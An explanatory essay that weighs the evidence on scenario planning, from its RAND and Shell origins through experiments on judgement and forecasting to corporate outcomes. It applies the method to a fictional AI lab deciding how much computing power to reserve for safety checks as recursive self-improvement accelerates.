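# How useful is scenario planning for preparing for recursive self-improvement?

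## What is scenario planning, and what is recursive self-improvement?

Scenario planning is a way of preparing for a future that nobody can forecast well. Planners write several coherent accounts of how that future could unfold, called scenarios, and test their decisions against each one. Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems design and build more capable successors, which then do the same.

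Governments and AI companies have begun to apply scenario planning to recursive self-improvement. In July 2026 the UK's Government Office for Science set out five scenarios for AI up to 2030 to help officials make more robust policy, according to Global Government Forum's *UK government sets out five AI scenarios to stress-test policy* (2026). The scenarios range from a slowdown in progress to a take-off. *When AI builds itself*, by Anthropic, a frontier lab (a company that develops the most capable AI models), describes three possible futures. In the fastest, AI systems build their own successors.

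### From RAND to Shell

Scenario planning began in the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a young analyst at the RAND Corporation, which did research for the US Air Force, started telling short stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Leo Rosten, one of the screenwriters Kahn spent time with near RAND's Californian offices, suggested the word "scenario", according to strategy+business' *The man who saw the future*. Kahn thought people had to think hard about a nuclear war to work out which civil preparations would save lives and which diplomatic moves would calm a crisis. Hughes (2011), in *The Methodological Basis for Low Carbon Scenarios*, doubts that this makes Kahn the founder of a method, since he left no procedure that others could repeat.

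The procedure came from the oil company Royal Dutch Shell. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history of Shell's scenarios, recounts that two of the company's planners, Pierre Wack and Ted Newland, took part in an exercise Kahn led at the Hudson Institute in 1967. In *Scenarios* (1985), Wack describes an early trial at Shell's French company. The planners built four scenarios by combining two uncertainties: whether natural gas would be plentiful or scarce, and whether France would open its oil market or keep it closed. By 1973 Shell was recommending the approach throughout the group and phasing out its computerised six-year forecasts. The method spread to other companies through Shell's reputation for having foreseen that year's oil crisis.

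Wack criticized forecasts because they are usually right, which teaches managers to trust them. Forecasts assume that tomorrow will resemble today, so they work in calm years but miss the one big shift that makes a whole strategy obsolete. Wack was nearly as critical of the French grid, which combined obvious uncertainties and produced only obvious and conflicting advice. But the grid did help the planners identify predetermined elements, meaning outcomes that were already settled. Wack gives the example of a monsoon on the upper Ganges, where once the rain has fallen, a flood downstream is certain to follow within days.

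Historians disagree about what Shell wanted from its scenarios. The usual account, given in Harvard Business Review (2013), is that they were meant to open executives' minds rather than to predict the future. *Ghost in a Shell* adds that Shell also had a less innocent purpose. It took the scenarios to Western governments to warn them about the oil-producing countries and to present itself as a guardian of the common interest. An AI lab that publishes scenarios about its own technology also has a stake in which future its readers find plausible, and it helps bring about the developments it describes, whereas Shell was facing a foreign cartel.

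### The procedure, with an example

The standard version of scenario planning is called intuitive logics, which *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty* (Chermack, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) traces to Kahn and Wack. Stratfor's *Scenario Planning and Strategic Forecasting* (2015) divides it into eight steps. For example, a fictional frontier lab could use these steps to decide how much of its computing power to reserve for safety work, which here means checking each new model for dangerous behaviour before anyone uses it.

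The planners start from a decision, such as what share of next year's computing power to set aside for checks. A question like "What will AI look like in 2030?" is too vague to plan against. Scenarios are useful for the decision about checks because the right share differs from one future to another.

Next they list the driving forces, which are whatever could change the answer. These range from immediate ones, such as customer demand and the price of chips, to more distant ones, such as rivals' releases, new laws, or a war that interrupts chip supply. According to Stratfor, a team starts to run out of forces to list at 70 or 80.

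Planners then sort the forces. *The Futures Toolkit*, the UK government's handbook for this kind of work, has participants chart each force by its importance and how certain its outcome is. Important forces with certain outcomes go straight into the plan (chips that have already shipped, for example, will arrive in every scenario). Important forces whose outcomes are uncertain are called critical uncertainties. The planners choose two of these as the axes of a grid. The two should be independent, or some corners of the grid will describe worlds that can't occur.

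Suppose the lab picks how often its research yields a new model, and how much computing power it takes to check one. A cheap check uses 1% of the lab's computing power for the year and an expensive one uses 4%. Multiplying by the number of models gives the reserve that each scenario requires:

| | Cheap checks | Expensive checks |
|---|---|---|
| A new model every six months | "Routine": 2% | "Long audit": 8% |
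| A new model every month | "Fast lane": 12% | "Backlog": 48% |

The team now writes up each corner as a story, often from newspaper headlines that participants invent. The story for "Backlog" might begin in January, when the lab's own models take over most of its training experiments. By April a new model appears every month, while a single check uses nearly five months of the 10% reserve that the lab had planned. By July three models are waiting in the queue, a rival has released something comparable, and the research director asks to use the unchecked models inside the company, where no customer will see them. Writing the story is useful because it leads the team to consider this request, which the grid would not have done.

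The planners then test the plan against each scenario, mostly with arithmetic. A reserve of 10% is more than enough in "Routine", enough in "Long audit", slightly short in "Fast lane" and far too small in "Backlog", where it covers about a fifth of what the lab needs. Reserving 48% from the start would be enough for "Backlog" but would leave at least three quarters of the reserve idle in the other three scenarios. So the planners look for options that make sense in all four, such as research into checks that need less computing power, or an arrangement that lets the lab move computing power from training to checks within a few days.

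The last step is to choose observable events or measurements, called signposts, that show which scenario is happening. Here the signposts are the gap between successive models and the computing power that the latest check used.

Stratfor estimates that a full scenario planning project takes three or four months. *The Futures Toolkit* advises looking at least five years ahead, and generally ten to twenty. These timescales suit an industry like oil, where Wack notes that a new facility typically took five years to bring into service. They are a poor fit for the lab in "Backlog", which would produce three or four new models while its planners were still writing about the first.

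### Forecasts, tabletop exercises and stress tests

A forecast is a claim about what will happen, preferably with a probability attached, and events can show it to be wrong. "This lab will release a model every month by 2028, with a probability of 30%" is a forecast. The scenario "Backlog" describes how monthly releases would affect the lab. Stratfor advises predicting whatever can be predicted and using scenarios for the rest.

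In a tabletop exercise, people play decision-makers who respond to an unfolding scenario while a facilitator guides the discussion. *Types of Training and Exercises*, from the US disaster agency FEMA, describes an informal, stress-free session in which participants work through a problem using their existing plans, without equipment or time pressure. In the simplest kind, according to FEMA's *Exercise Descriptions*, the emergency stays the same throughout. The lab could hold one in an afternoon by putting the research director, the security chief and the head of computing in a room, telling them that three models are waiting for checks, and asking what they would do on Monday. RAND ran similar games with people playing generals, and Hughes criticizes them because players have to guess at the motives of people from other countries and cultures. Someone playing a rival lab's chief executive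 would also have to guess at that person's motives.

In a stress test, planners start from the plan and assess in which conditions it would succeed and in which it would fail. They also call this wind-tunnelling, after the way model aeroplanes are tested. The UK government has a separate worksheet for it, *Policy Stress-testing*, and *The Futures Toolkit* lists it as optional once a team has its scenarios. An organisation can therefore publish a set of scenarios without testing any plan against them.

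### Recursive self-improvement as a range

According to *RSI Is the New AGI*, the idea of recursive self-improvement goes back to the mathematician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a sufficiently advanced machine could improve its own design and soon surpass human intelligence. Such a rapid, self-reinforcing rise in AI capability is now called an intelligence explosion.

Most researchers who work on the subject expect full recursive self-improvement to arrive gradually, if at all. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 of them in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, and 17 described much the same path. (The interviewers had invited 182, so people with an interest in the topic are probably over-represented.) On this path, AI first assists researchers, who work faster but still oversee everything. Later,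 AI does most of the work while people set the direction and judge the results. Finally, AI runs the whole research cycle and builds its successor unaided. "Automated AI research" covers this whole range, and "full recursive self-improvement" means only the final stage.

Two people could agree on every fact about today's AI systems and still disagree about whether automated AI research has arrived, because some definitions are stricter than others. Field and colleagues told their interviewees to think of systems that "meaningfully contribute" to the development of frontier models. They also cite a stricter definition, under which a system must be able to replace any remote research worker at a leading AI company. Today's systems meet only the first. The feedback can start before systems meet the stricter definition. Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) point out in *From AGI to ASI* that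 AI which produces better training data for the next generation of models already closes part of the loop, and they think this is plausibly happening now.

The speed-up factor measures how many times faster AI progress runs with AI assistance than without it. At a factor of 4, a lab makes a year's progress in three months.

The lab's speed-up factor is easy to confuse with the increase in each person's output. In March 2026, the median respondent among 130 Anthropic research staff reported producing about four times as much with AI as without it, an estimate Anthropic considers somewhat high. Even if the estimate were exact, the lab's speed-up factor could be much lower. Suppose coding takes up half of a project and AI makes it four times faster. Coding then takes an eighth of the original project time, the other work still takes half, and the whole project takes five eighths as long, which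 is a speed-up factor of only 1.6. This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts that haven't sped up limit the overall gain. At Anthropic, human review of code has already become the new bottleneck.

Whether full recursive self-improvement would cause an explosion depends on what happens to such bottlenecks. In ordinary exponential growth, each doubling takes as long as the one before. If better AI also makes research faster, the doublings could get shorter. If the first took a year, the second six months, the third three months and so on, infinitely many would in theory fit into two years. Genewein and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, call sustained growth of this kind a strong assumption, because physical systems normally hit limits long before that point. They add that nobody knows where the limits lie for AI research. Among the people Field and colleagues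 interviewed, academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at frontier labs.

By December 2026, AI systems were writing most of the code at the leading labs. At Anthropic, they had also carried out a safety research project in which people chose the problem and the scoring, and the AI designed every experiment. No lab had a system that could build its successor unaided.

### Three jobs for a scenario

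A scenario about recursive self-improvement could do three different jobs, and success looks different in each.

A scenario could change what people expect. Wack came to see this as the real aim, because managers act on a mental model of the world, and scenarios that don't change that model are "like water on a stone". At the fictional lab, the scenario needs to reach the planner who takes for granted that new AI models will come six months apart. It has worked if that planner's expectations move towards what the evidence supports.

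Scenario planning could be used to test a plan, as the grid did with the 10% reserve. The test is useful if it leads to a better plan. If a lab's managers found "Backlog" fascinating but kept the 10% reserve out of habit, they gained nothing from the test.

Or it could fix an action in advance. Signposts alone don't do this. In Stratfor's version, planners watch the early indicators until they feel confident about which scenario is unfolding, and only then start on the matching strategy. Somebody still has to decide that there is enough evidence, probably in the same week that a rival releases a new model. A trigger settles that beforehand, because it is a signpost with a threshold at which a named party must take an agreed action. The lab's trigger could be that if two successive models appear less than three months apart, the head of computing doubles the reserve within a week. The faster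 research runs, the more a lab loses by leaving such decisions open. At a speed-up factor of 4, a lab that takes three months to decide what to do lets a year's worth of progress go by.

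## Do scenarios improve people's judgement?

Scenarios could change people's judgement in three ways, which writers on the subject often don't distinguish. They could make people less confident and more willing to allow for a wider range of outcomes, lead them to make different decisions, or make their forecasts more accurate. The first two changes don't imply the third, since a person can lose confidence in a correct forecast or replace one bad plan with another.

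The strongest evidence is that scenarios change people's choices. In several experiments, people who worked with scenarios picked options that were more flexible or that held up across more futures. Scenarios made people less certain in some experiments but not in others. A short course in scenario thinking improved accuracy slightly in a large randomised test, but scenarios made forecasts worse in other experiments.

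There is little evidence on whether scenarios improve people's judgement. In *The value of experiments in futures and foresight science*, Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2023) describe experiments on scenario planning as extremely rare. They think none has met the highest standard, which would require randomly selecting real strategy-makers and randomly assigning them to use scenarios or not. It is hard to give scenarios to half of a company's managers and stop them from talking to the other half, so most experimenters have used students.

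### Do people become less certain?

People tend to be overconfident about numbers they can't look up. When they give a range they think is 90% likely to contain the right answer, the answer falls outside it far more than 10% of the time. Paul Schoemaker, in *Multiple Scenario Development* (1993), tested whether scenarios could correct this. MBA students gave a best guess and a 90% range for quantities such as a company's profit margin or market share. They then worked through scenarios and answered again, this time with wider ranges.

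Schoemaker's explanation was that scenarios use one bias to offset another. People often judge a detailed story to be more likely than its bare outline, although adding detail can never make a story more likely. Psychologists call this error the conjunction fallacy. A vivid story about a terrible year for the company makes such a year feel possible, so the student widens the range to include it.

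Schoemaker had no comparison group, so the scenarios may not have caused the change. Students might have widened their ranges because they answered the same question twice. Some questions also had little to do with anything the students would manage, such as how many medals a country would win at the next Olympics.

In a 1996 experiment by Kuhn and Sniezek, psychology undergraduates forecast quantities such as Chicago's murder rate and the world's population over five decades. Those who had read one or more scenarios were more confident in their forecasts than a comparison group who had read none.

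In *Effect of Scenario Planning on Field Experts' Judgment of Long-Range Investment Decisions*, Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2014) ran day-long workshops at three American transport agencies that were planning 30 years of freight investment in ports, railways and roads. The participants included owners of haulage firms, transport executives and government planners. In the first two workshops, each expert said beforehand whether the agency should make each investment, and how confident they were. They answered again after spending the morning on a single scenario, and once more after seeing all three or four.

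On average, the experts' confidence didn't change. The first workshop, at Washington State's transport department, produced 343 pairs of before-and-after judgements. Experts held 158 of these with the highest level of confidence before the workshop and 157 after. But many individual judgements did change, as Phadnis, Caplice and Sheffi (2016) point out in *How Scenario Planning Influences Strategic Decisions*, with 51 falling from the highest level and 50 rising to it. At the second workshop, held at an ocean port, average confidence was 81% both before and after, although about 70% of the judgements had changed in some way.

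These results don't directly contradict Schoemaker's, because the two teams measured different things. An expert could allow for a wider range of freight traffic and still be just as sure the port needs a new rail line. But Derbyshire and colleagues ran an experiment similar to Schoemaker's and didn't get the same result either.

The wording of the exercise might matter. Scenario planners usually ask for outcomes that are extreme but still "plausible", on the theory that this frees people from thinking about odds. Derbyshire, Dhami and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Scenario Planning to Create an Expectation for Surprises*, tested this on 264 graduates recruited online. Everyone saw diagrams of the forces that drive British house prices and deaths from Covid-19, along with the current figures. The researchers then asked some participants for "probable" high and low values for the following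 year, some for "plausible" ones and some for "surprising" ones.

House prices started from about £264,000, and the average gap between the high and low values was roughly £76,000 for "probable", £91,000 for "plausible" and £193,000 for "surprising". The difference between "surprising" and "plausible" was about two thirds of a standard deviation (a measure of how much individual answers vary), a fairly large effect. For Covid deaths, that difference was smaller, at 0.29 standard deviations, and "plausible" ranges weren't significantly wider than "probable" ones.

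A team that writes scenarios of recursive self-improvement could easily copy this by asking what would surprise its members as well as what they find plausible. It's unclear whether this would improve their ranges. A wider range is better only if the old one was too narrow, and the researchers didn't check the ranges against what happened. The participants also worked alone for about 20 minutes, whereas real scenario planning is a group activity.

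### Do people choose differently?

In the port workshop, Phadnis and colleagues randomly assigned each expert to one scenario, keeping the mix of organisations similar in each group, so they could measure how a single scenario affects people's advice. After a morning on one scenario, experts had changed 71% of their judgements. When a group had rated an investment useful in its scenario, 63% of the changes favoured it, compared with 47% across all investments. When the group had rated it wasteful, 69% of the changes went against it, compared with 53% across all investments.

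Part of this pattern is circular, since the same experts decided which investments counted as useful. Still, it suggests that people who study only one scenario come to favour whatever suits it. If everyone at a frontier lab has read the same gripping account of a fast take-off, they will probably favour plans for a fast take-off, however likely it is.

What people hear before they start can have a similar effect. *There Is No Such Thing As Unbiased Scenario Planning* describes laboratory and field studies in which researchers first gave managers, executives and postgraduate students real but one-sided views of the business environment. This greatly changed how they saw the future and which scenarios they built. So whoever writes a workshop's briefing pack has a good deal of influence over its results, and at a lab that person will often be an employee with views about how fast AI is moving.

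Looking at several scenarios together seems to lead people to favour flexible options. In the third freight workshop, at a federal agency, 27 experts chose between four ways of investing in each of 13 kinds of infrastructure. The least flexible was to build specific projects straight away. A more flexible one was to give money to a region and choose the projects later. The experts recommended the least flexible option 65% of the time before the workshop and 50% afterwards, while support for the regional option rose from 12% to 23%.

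Scenario planners hope for this kind of shift. For the fictional lab, it would mean keeping computing power that can move from training to checks within days. But there was no comparison group, because the agencies wanted advice from everyone who came. The participants had also spent the afternoon discussing which investments held up in every scenario, and the questionnaire pointed out how flexible each option was, so some of them may have given the answer these suggested. The statistical test also treated 351 recommendations from only 27 people as independent, which makes the result look more certain than it is.

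A study with a comparison group points the same way. *Testing the Scenario Hypothesis* (Gong, Lempert and colleagues, 2017) asked people to recommend a strategy for managing a fishery. One group used a computer tool that presented the uncertainty as scenarios, and the other used a version that presented forecasts. Both groups explored the options in much the same way, but the scenario group more often chose robust strategies, ones that did well across the whole range of possible conditions. The researchers attributed this mostly to the scenario group paying more attention to the worst cases, which is useful if people normally neglect them but harmful if they already worry about them too much.

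*Cognitive benefits of scenario planning* (Meissner and Wulf, 2013) examines the framing bias, people's tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. For example, managers may approve a plan described as keeping 90 of 100 jobs but reject the same plan described as cutting 10. The study randomly assigned 252 graduate management students to go through a full scenario process, part of one, or neither. Scenario planning reduced the bias. It also improved the quality of decisions more than traditional planning tools did, but the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just put effort into an elaborate process are likely to feel that they decided well.

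*Overcoming strategic persistence* (Healey and Hodgkinson, 2024) used a measure of success that didn't depend on participants' opinions. Participants ran a business over several rounds of a simulation in which the strategy that worked at first later failed. Those who had imagined different futures for their industry were more likely to believe in a new strategy, and therefore to switch to the winning one. The weakness of this design is that switching was always the right answer, so a technique that made people abandon good strategies as readily as bad ones would have done just as well.

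Scenarios also had less effect on the players who had done best with the old strategy. Phadnis and colleagues found something similar among the freight experts. At the port, experts changed 71% of all their judgements after one scenario, but only 37% of those they had been certain of. Some of that gap may be an artefact, because someone who is already certain can't become more so when a scenario supports them. The executives of a successful frontier lab could easily be both certain and used to winning. If so, a scenario workshop would have the least effect on the people who make the final decisions.

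The experts in the freight workshops didn't have to answer for their advice and took part only once, whereas Shell's managers went through the process repeatedly. Phadnis and colleagues note that repeated use could have a different effect, and that it would be worth finding out how long the effect of a single workshop lasts. That duration matters for a lab that holds a workshop in January and faces the real decision in September.

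### Do forecasts become more accurate?

The best-known evidence that scenarios can do harm comes from the political psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) compared experts' forecasts with what later happened. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things through one big idea, and "foxes", who draw on many. The foxes forecast better and learned more from their mistakes. When an outcome surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% of the amount they should have, compared with 19% for hedgehogs.

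Tetlock found that when experts worked through scenarios of how various political futures could come about, they raised their probabilities for those futures so far that the totals passed 100%, which is impossible for futures that exclude one another. The foxes were more prone to this than the hedgehogs, even though open-minded people might seem likely to gain the most from scenarios. Someone good at imagining alternatives can think of a convincing way for almost any outcome to happen.

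The effect is easiest to see with numbers. Suppose a planner at the fictional lab first estimates the probability of each of the four scenarios as a whole. The planner then splits each scenario into two stories with different main causes. "Backlog", for example, could happen because the lab's own AI speeds up its research, or because a rival's releases force the lab to hurry. The planner estimates each story separately and adds them up. The numbers here are invented:

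| Scenario | Estimated as a whole | First story | Second story | Sum of the two stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Routine" | 40% | 30% | 20% | 50% |
| "Long audit" | 30% | 25% | 15% | 40% |
| "Fast lane" | 20% | 20% | 10% | 30% |
| "Backlog" | 10% | 15% | 10% | 25% |
| Total | 100% | | | 145% |

Each estimate looks reasonable on its own. While the planner is thinking about a rival's releases, 10% seems modest, and they aren't thinking about the other seven stories. Each story is also vivid enough to feel more likely than it should, which is the conjunction fallacy again. So the mechanism that Schoemaker hoped would correct overconfidence may also inflate the probabilities.

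Dividing each probability by 1.45 brings the total back to 100%, but the estimates are still distorted. "Backlog", the worst case, rises from 10% to 17%, and "Routine" falls from 40% to 34%, even though the planner has learned nothing new about the world.

Some of the increase may be a correction. Perhaps the planner had never considered that a rival could force the pace, and 17% is closer to the truth than the first estimate. This does happen, and helping people notice such routes is a large part of what scenarios are for. But the total of 145% shows that at least some of the increase is an error, and the planner can't tell which part. It would help to write down the first estimates, return to them after the exercise, and ask what new fact or argument justifies each change. Many scenario planners prefer to leave out the numbers, but that would only hide the problem, since readers of a vivid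 story will form an impression of how likely it is anyway.

Scenarios can also harm much more ordinary forecasts. In an experiment on production planning, participants forecast demand for a product and decided how much to make. Some saw only past sales figures, while others also saw a best-case and a worst-case scenario. Those with the scenarios forecast less accurately and chose production levels further from the optimum. Seeing opposite scenarios didn't keep their judgement balanced, because they tended to favour whichever one matched the latest sales figure and discount the other. An AI lab would make the same mistake if it took the fast scenario seriously just after an impressive model release and the slow scenario seriously just after a disappointing one.

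The best evidence in favour of scenarios comes from a forecasting tournament that an American intelligence research agency sponsored from 2011 to 2013. In *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, Mellers, Ungar, Tetlock and colleagues (2014) report randomly assigning volunteers to scenario training, probability training or no training. Nearly 1,600 people took part in this comparison in the first year. They answered questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and 85 of the questions had known answers by the end of the year.

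Scenario training took about 45 minutes. It taught forecasters to imagine new futures, consider more possibilities and draw decision trees. They also learned to avoid predicting too much change and to keep their probabilities from adding up to more than 100%. Probability training instead taught forecasters to start from how often similar events had happened, average several estimates and watch for overconfidence.

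Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for a completely wrong one. Someone who gives an event a 90% chance scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it doesn't. The average scores in the first year, for questions that stayed open for at least a month, were as follows (lower is better):

| Training | Alone, first week | Alone, last week | In a team, first week | In a team, last week |
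|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.44 | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.22 |
| Scenario | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Probability | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.35 | 0.19 |

Across all questions, people with scenario training did better than untrained people, by about a fifth of a standard deviation, judging from the statistics Mellers and colleagues report. People with probability training did better still. In teams, scenario training seems to have helped most in a question's first week, when there was little news to go on. By the last week, teams with scenario training were slightly less accurate than untrained teams.

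It's unclear how much of the gain came from imagining futures. The scenario course also warned against the error Tetlock had found, and that warning may account for much of the gain. The tournament's questions had definite answers and stayed open for only about three months on average. Forecasting when AI systems will take over most of a lab's research is a much vaguer task, with few similar events to count, so probability training might help less there. In the tournament, though, probability training clearly worked better than the scenario course, and for the second year Mellers and colleagues kept it and dropped the scenario course.

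## Do organisations that use scenarios make better decisions?

Nobody has shown that organisations that use scenarios make better decisions overall. The evidence consists of the history of one famous company, a few studies that compare planning with profits, and case studies, most of which report successes. A scenario exercise can improve participants' judgement without helping their organisation, because they may not be the ones who make the decisions.

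### Shell and the oil shock of 1973

In October 1973, oil-producing countries cut supplies and raised prices, which soon roughly quadrupled. The usual story is that Shell handled the crisis better than its rivals because it had already imagined it. Shell (2013) credits the 1973 scenarios with gains "running into the billions of dollars" from selling refineries and other installations or deciding not to replace them.

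The scenarios got the cause of the shock right, but not its date or size. In September 1972, Wack's team presented scenarios that placed the disruption in 1975, when producers and oil companies were due to renegotiate a price agreement. The highest price in the January 1973 scenario book was $6.15 a barrel, according to Jefferson (2022), in *A History of Energy and Societal Scenarios for a World in Transition*. Jefferson, who became Shell's chief economist a year later, recalls that the actual rise was in line with his own guess of $10 to $12.

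Later accounts also exaggerate the story. Schoemaker and Phadnis (2025), in *How to Make Scenario Planning Stick*, write that one of Shell's first scenarios anticipated the tripling of oil prices. In Wack's own description of the 1971 scenarios, it is the tax producing countries collect on each barrel that triples, and that tax was only part of the price.

Shell was not the only oil company to see trouble ahead. *Ghost in a Shell* mentions a BP study that foresaw that OPEC, the producers' cartel, would limit supply. *‘No Solution to the Immediate Crisis’* (Turnbull, 2022) points out that other oil companies also warned governments about coming shortages. For *Living in the Futures*, Wilkinson and Kupers (2013) interviewed almost every surviving veteran of Shell's scenario team. Although both writers had worked for Shell, they found "no solid examples" of the company anticipating events better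 than its competitors.

Shell could still have gained by acting sooner than its rivals on the same information, but Wack's account suggests that most of the company didn't act sooner. The first scenarios led to no action. After the presentation in September 1972, top managers extended scenario planning to more of the company and decided to warn governments. But over the following months, no more than a third of Shell's main decision centres prepared for a crisis. The rest were convinced only when the crisis arrived in October 1973.

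The scenarios seem to have been more useful after the shock, because they had given managers an explanation for it. Before 1973, an oil company that built too many refineries could count on demand growing enough to fill them within a year or two. Wack's team had warned that this growth was coming to an end, so managers had reason not to just wait out the slump. In 1975, when Shell's chemicals business was considering a major expansion, Jefferson used the scenarios to help persuade its planners that customers were only restocking. In 1981 he used a scenario called "Hard Times" to argue successfully against expanding Shell's European refineries.

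Decisions like these could have saved a great deal of money. To find out how much of that saving was due to the scenarios, we would have to compare Shell with its rivals, which also had good reasons to build fewer refineries once demand slowed.

Other decisions turned out badly. A 1971 scenario in which coal and nuclear power gained ground led Shell to buy half of Gulf General Atomics, a nuclear reactor company, in 1973. Shell gave up its share in 1981, after concluding that nobody could build the reactor profitably at realistic prices. Jimmy Davidson, Shell's former head of planning, recalled that the scenario team's work had "resulted directly in the Group's investment" in coal and nuclear power.

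The planners also missed later shocks. In 1976 Jefferson had a hunch that the Shah of Iran would fall, which happened three years later, but only one colleague on the scenario team agreed. Jefferson also faults Wack and Newland for preparing too late for the collapse in oil prices that followed. The introduction to Wack's article gives a more flattering account, in which Shell sold its surplus oil before the collapse while other companies were stockpiling. Neither source is neutral, and Jefferson's is a memoir that usually presents Jefferson as right and often presents Wack as wrong.

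Historians disagree about whether the scenarios affected Shell's operations at all. Fosbrook (2017), in *How Scenarios Became Corporate Strategies*, argues that the method gained its standing through the "thought leadership" industry, in which companies relied on the personal authority of charismatic planners. Turnbull accepts much of this but concludes from Wack's papers that the forecasts did influence the company. Wilkinson and Kupers think that scenarios about a particular project, country or investment led to better decisions, while the famous global ones helped "only indirectly". Their evidence is mostly the memories of people who made or used the scenarios.

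Even if the scenarios did help Shell after the shock, an AI lab might not get the same benefit, because it would have far less time to learn from events before its next big decision.

### Do companies that plan this way earn more?

If scenarios improve decisions, companies that use them should do better over time. The European Environment Agency's *Looking back on looking forward* (2009), a review by RAND researchers of 52 studies, found only one that had measured this directly. Phelps, Chan and Kapsalis (2001) examined British water companies and IT consultancies in that study.

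The review gives two different accounts of their results. Its main text reports that scenario use was associated with higher profits and returns on capital in both industries. Its annotated bibliography, which summarises another researcher's reading of the study, describes the results for water companies as mixed. On that reading, IT consultancies that used scenarios had better profits and returns, but the link with customer-related measures was weaker.

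Later studies looked at corporate foresight, a broader term for how companies watch for change and prepare for it. René Rohrbeck and Jan Oliver Schwarz surveyed 77 large companies and found that formal foresight helped the companies notice change, interpret it, influence others and learn. Surveys like this are better at showing what companies believe they gained than whether they earned more.

Rohrbeck and Kum (2018) went further by following companies over time. They assessed in 2008 whether each firm's foresight practices matched its need for them, then looked at its results in 2015. The well-prepared firms were 33% more profitable than the average, and their growth in market value was 200% higher. Because foresight was measured first, the profits in 2015 can't have caused it. But a company that was already doing well in 2008 could afford good planners and was also likely to be doing well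 seven years later. Scenarios were also only one of the foresight practices the study measured.

Differences in management can distort any comparison between companies that use scenarios and companies that don't. Capable managers are more likely to set up a planning department and more likely to make a profit, and they might make the same profit without the department. Differences in company size can also distort the comparison. The European Environment Agency's review notes that most companies that use scenarios are large, need a lot of capital and plan more than ten years ahead, so a study could end up comparing oil companies with much smaller businesses.

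Researchers can also overestimate the benefits of scenarios if they study only the firms that survive. Suppose 20 firms use scenarios and make bolder bets as a result. Ten go bankrupt and the other ten earn a 15% return. Another 20 firms don't use scenarios, and all of them survive and earn 10%. A researcher who surveys the surviving firms will find that scenario users earn returns 50% higher than the others, but will miss the ten that went bankrupt.

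Case studies have a similar bias. Consultants have little reason to publish failures, and their clients have even less. *Towards a (Pragmatic) Science of Strategic Intervention* criticises the literature for being full of apparent success stories, which reveal little about the method's limits or how it works.

The European Environment Agency's review concluded that there was "little compelling evidence" for the large claims that people often make about scenarios. The few existing evaluations had generally found scenarios useful, but the reviewers couldn't find any study that had thoroughly checked, after the event, whether organisations that used them had ended up with more robust strategies. The review is now 17 years old, but Schoemaker and Phadnis still argued mainly from individual cases in 2025.

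The review also gives reason to doubt that scenarios prepare organisations for surprises. One of the studies it covers compared 22 scenario projects and found that half contained no sudden breaks with the past, including all those based on computer models. This is a serious weakness for anyone preparing for recursive self-improvement, since an intelligence explosion would be such a break.

### A threat with no good answer

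According to the same review, scenarios have less effect when they identify a threat for which there is no viable response. The only evidence the review cites for this is a single failed exercise, which Hodgkinson and Wright (2002) described in *Confronting strategic inertia in a top management team*. Wright, van der Heijden and colleagues (2007) retell the case with extracts from interviews in *Scenario planning interventions in organizations*.

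The company, which Hodgkinson and Wright call Beta Co, relied on one main product that new technology threatened to make obsolete. They interviewed all nine senior managers before the exercise and found that the managers understood the danger. One predicted that the company wouldn't exist in ten years if it carried on as it was. But the managers were also afraid of moving into new markets. One said the team were "talented amateurs" in those markets, and their latest experimental venture had been slow and disappointing.

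Wright and colleagues explain what was happening with the psychologists Janis and Mann's theory of how people cope with hard decisions. People carry on as they are if that seems safe, and change if carrying on seems dangerous but changing seems safe. When both seem dangerous, people who think a better option exists search for it carefully if they have time and panic if they don't. People who see no hope of a better option avoid the decision to protect themselves from the stress.

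Beta's managers avoided the decision in every way the theory describes. They put it off. The manager who said that diversifying was crucial "now" also thought the business would probably still be fine in ten years without it. They passed the decision on to others. The manager who expected the company to disappear said it was up to the board. They also talked up the existing strategy. One manager, who feared that new technology could kill the main product, took comfort in the idea that Beta might become its only supplier.

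The managers said all this before the exercise, so the scenarios can't have started the avoidance. Wright and colleagues argue that scenarios reinforce it, because vivid stories about the current strategy failing bring the stress back, and if the exercise doesn't produce an acceptable alternative, managers cope as they did before. At Beta, the exercise met with open scepticism and withdrawal.

This explanation is plausible, but it rests on one company. Hodgkinson and Wright also ran the exercise themselves, and consultants might prefer to blame a failure on the client's psychology rather than on their own method. Some of what looks like avoidance could have been reasonable, because the decision may have belonged to the board. O'Keefe and Wright's *Non-receptive organizational contexts and scenario planning interventions* describes another failed exercise. The chief executive's ambitions prevailed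 there despite strong pressure to rethink a fragile strategy, so the cause may have been power as much as anxiety.

A frontier lab could easily be in Beta's position. Suppose the fictional lab's managers believe that using unchecked models is dangerous and that waiting would give a rival the lead. "Backlog" then presents them with a threat and two bad options. They might say that the problem is still years away, that governments should deal with it, or that their own checks are already the best in the industry. A more frightening version of "Backlog" would probably make them more likely to say such things. Giving them a better option, such as cheaper checks or an agreement under which the rival also waits, would be more useful.

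### When scenarios do change decisions

The timing of an exercise seems to matter. Wright and colleagues think the best time is after managers have recognised a serious threat but before they have started to avoid it. Nobody knows how long that period lasts, or whether it exists in every case. Interviews beforehand can show whether a team is ready, and a lab could hold them in a few days. If the answers resemble those at Beta, the planners should probably look for workable options before they write scenarios.

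Scenarios are also more useful when the people who will make the decision take part. Schoemaker and Phadnis describe a project on electric lorries at a large American transport company, where senior managers had lively discussions but were reluctant to show the results to top executives. One engineer worried that the scenarios would look like "fiction rather than solid future planning". At a city water utility, a planning team handed its finished scenarios to operational managers, most of whom didn't know what to do with them. When someone proposed another exercise ten years later, few people were interested.

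Shell had the same problem at first, because a small team in London wrote the early scenarios without involving enough senior leaders. Schoemaker and Phadnis think the later scenarios, which senior leaders regarded as their own, had far more influence, though they may have been less brilliant. A lab might therefore gain more from an ordinary scenario that its research director helped write than from an excellent one by an outside think tank.

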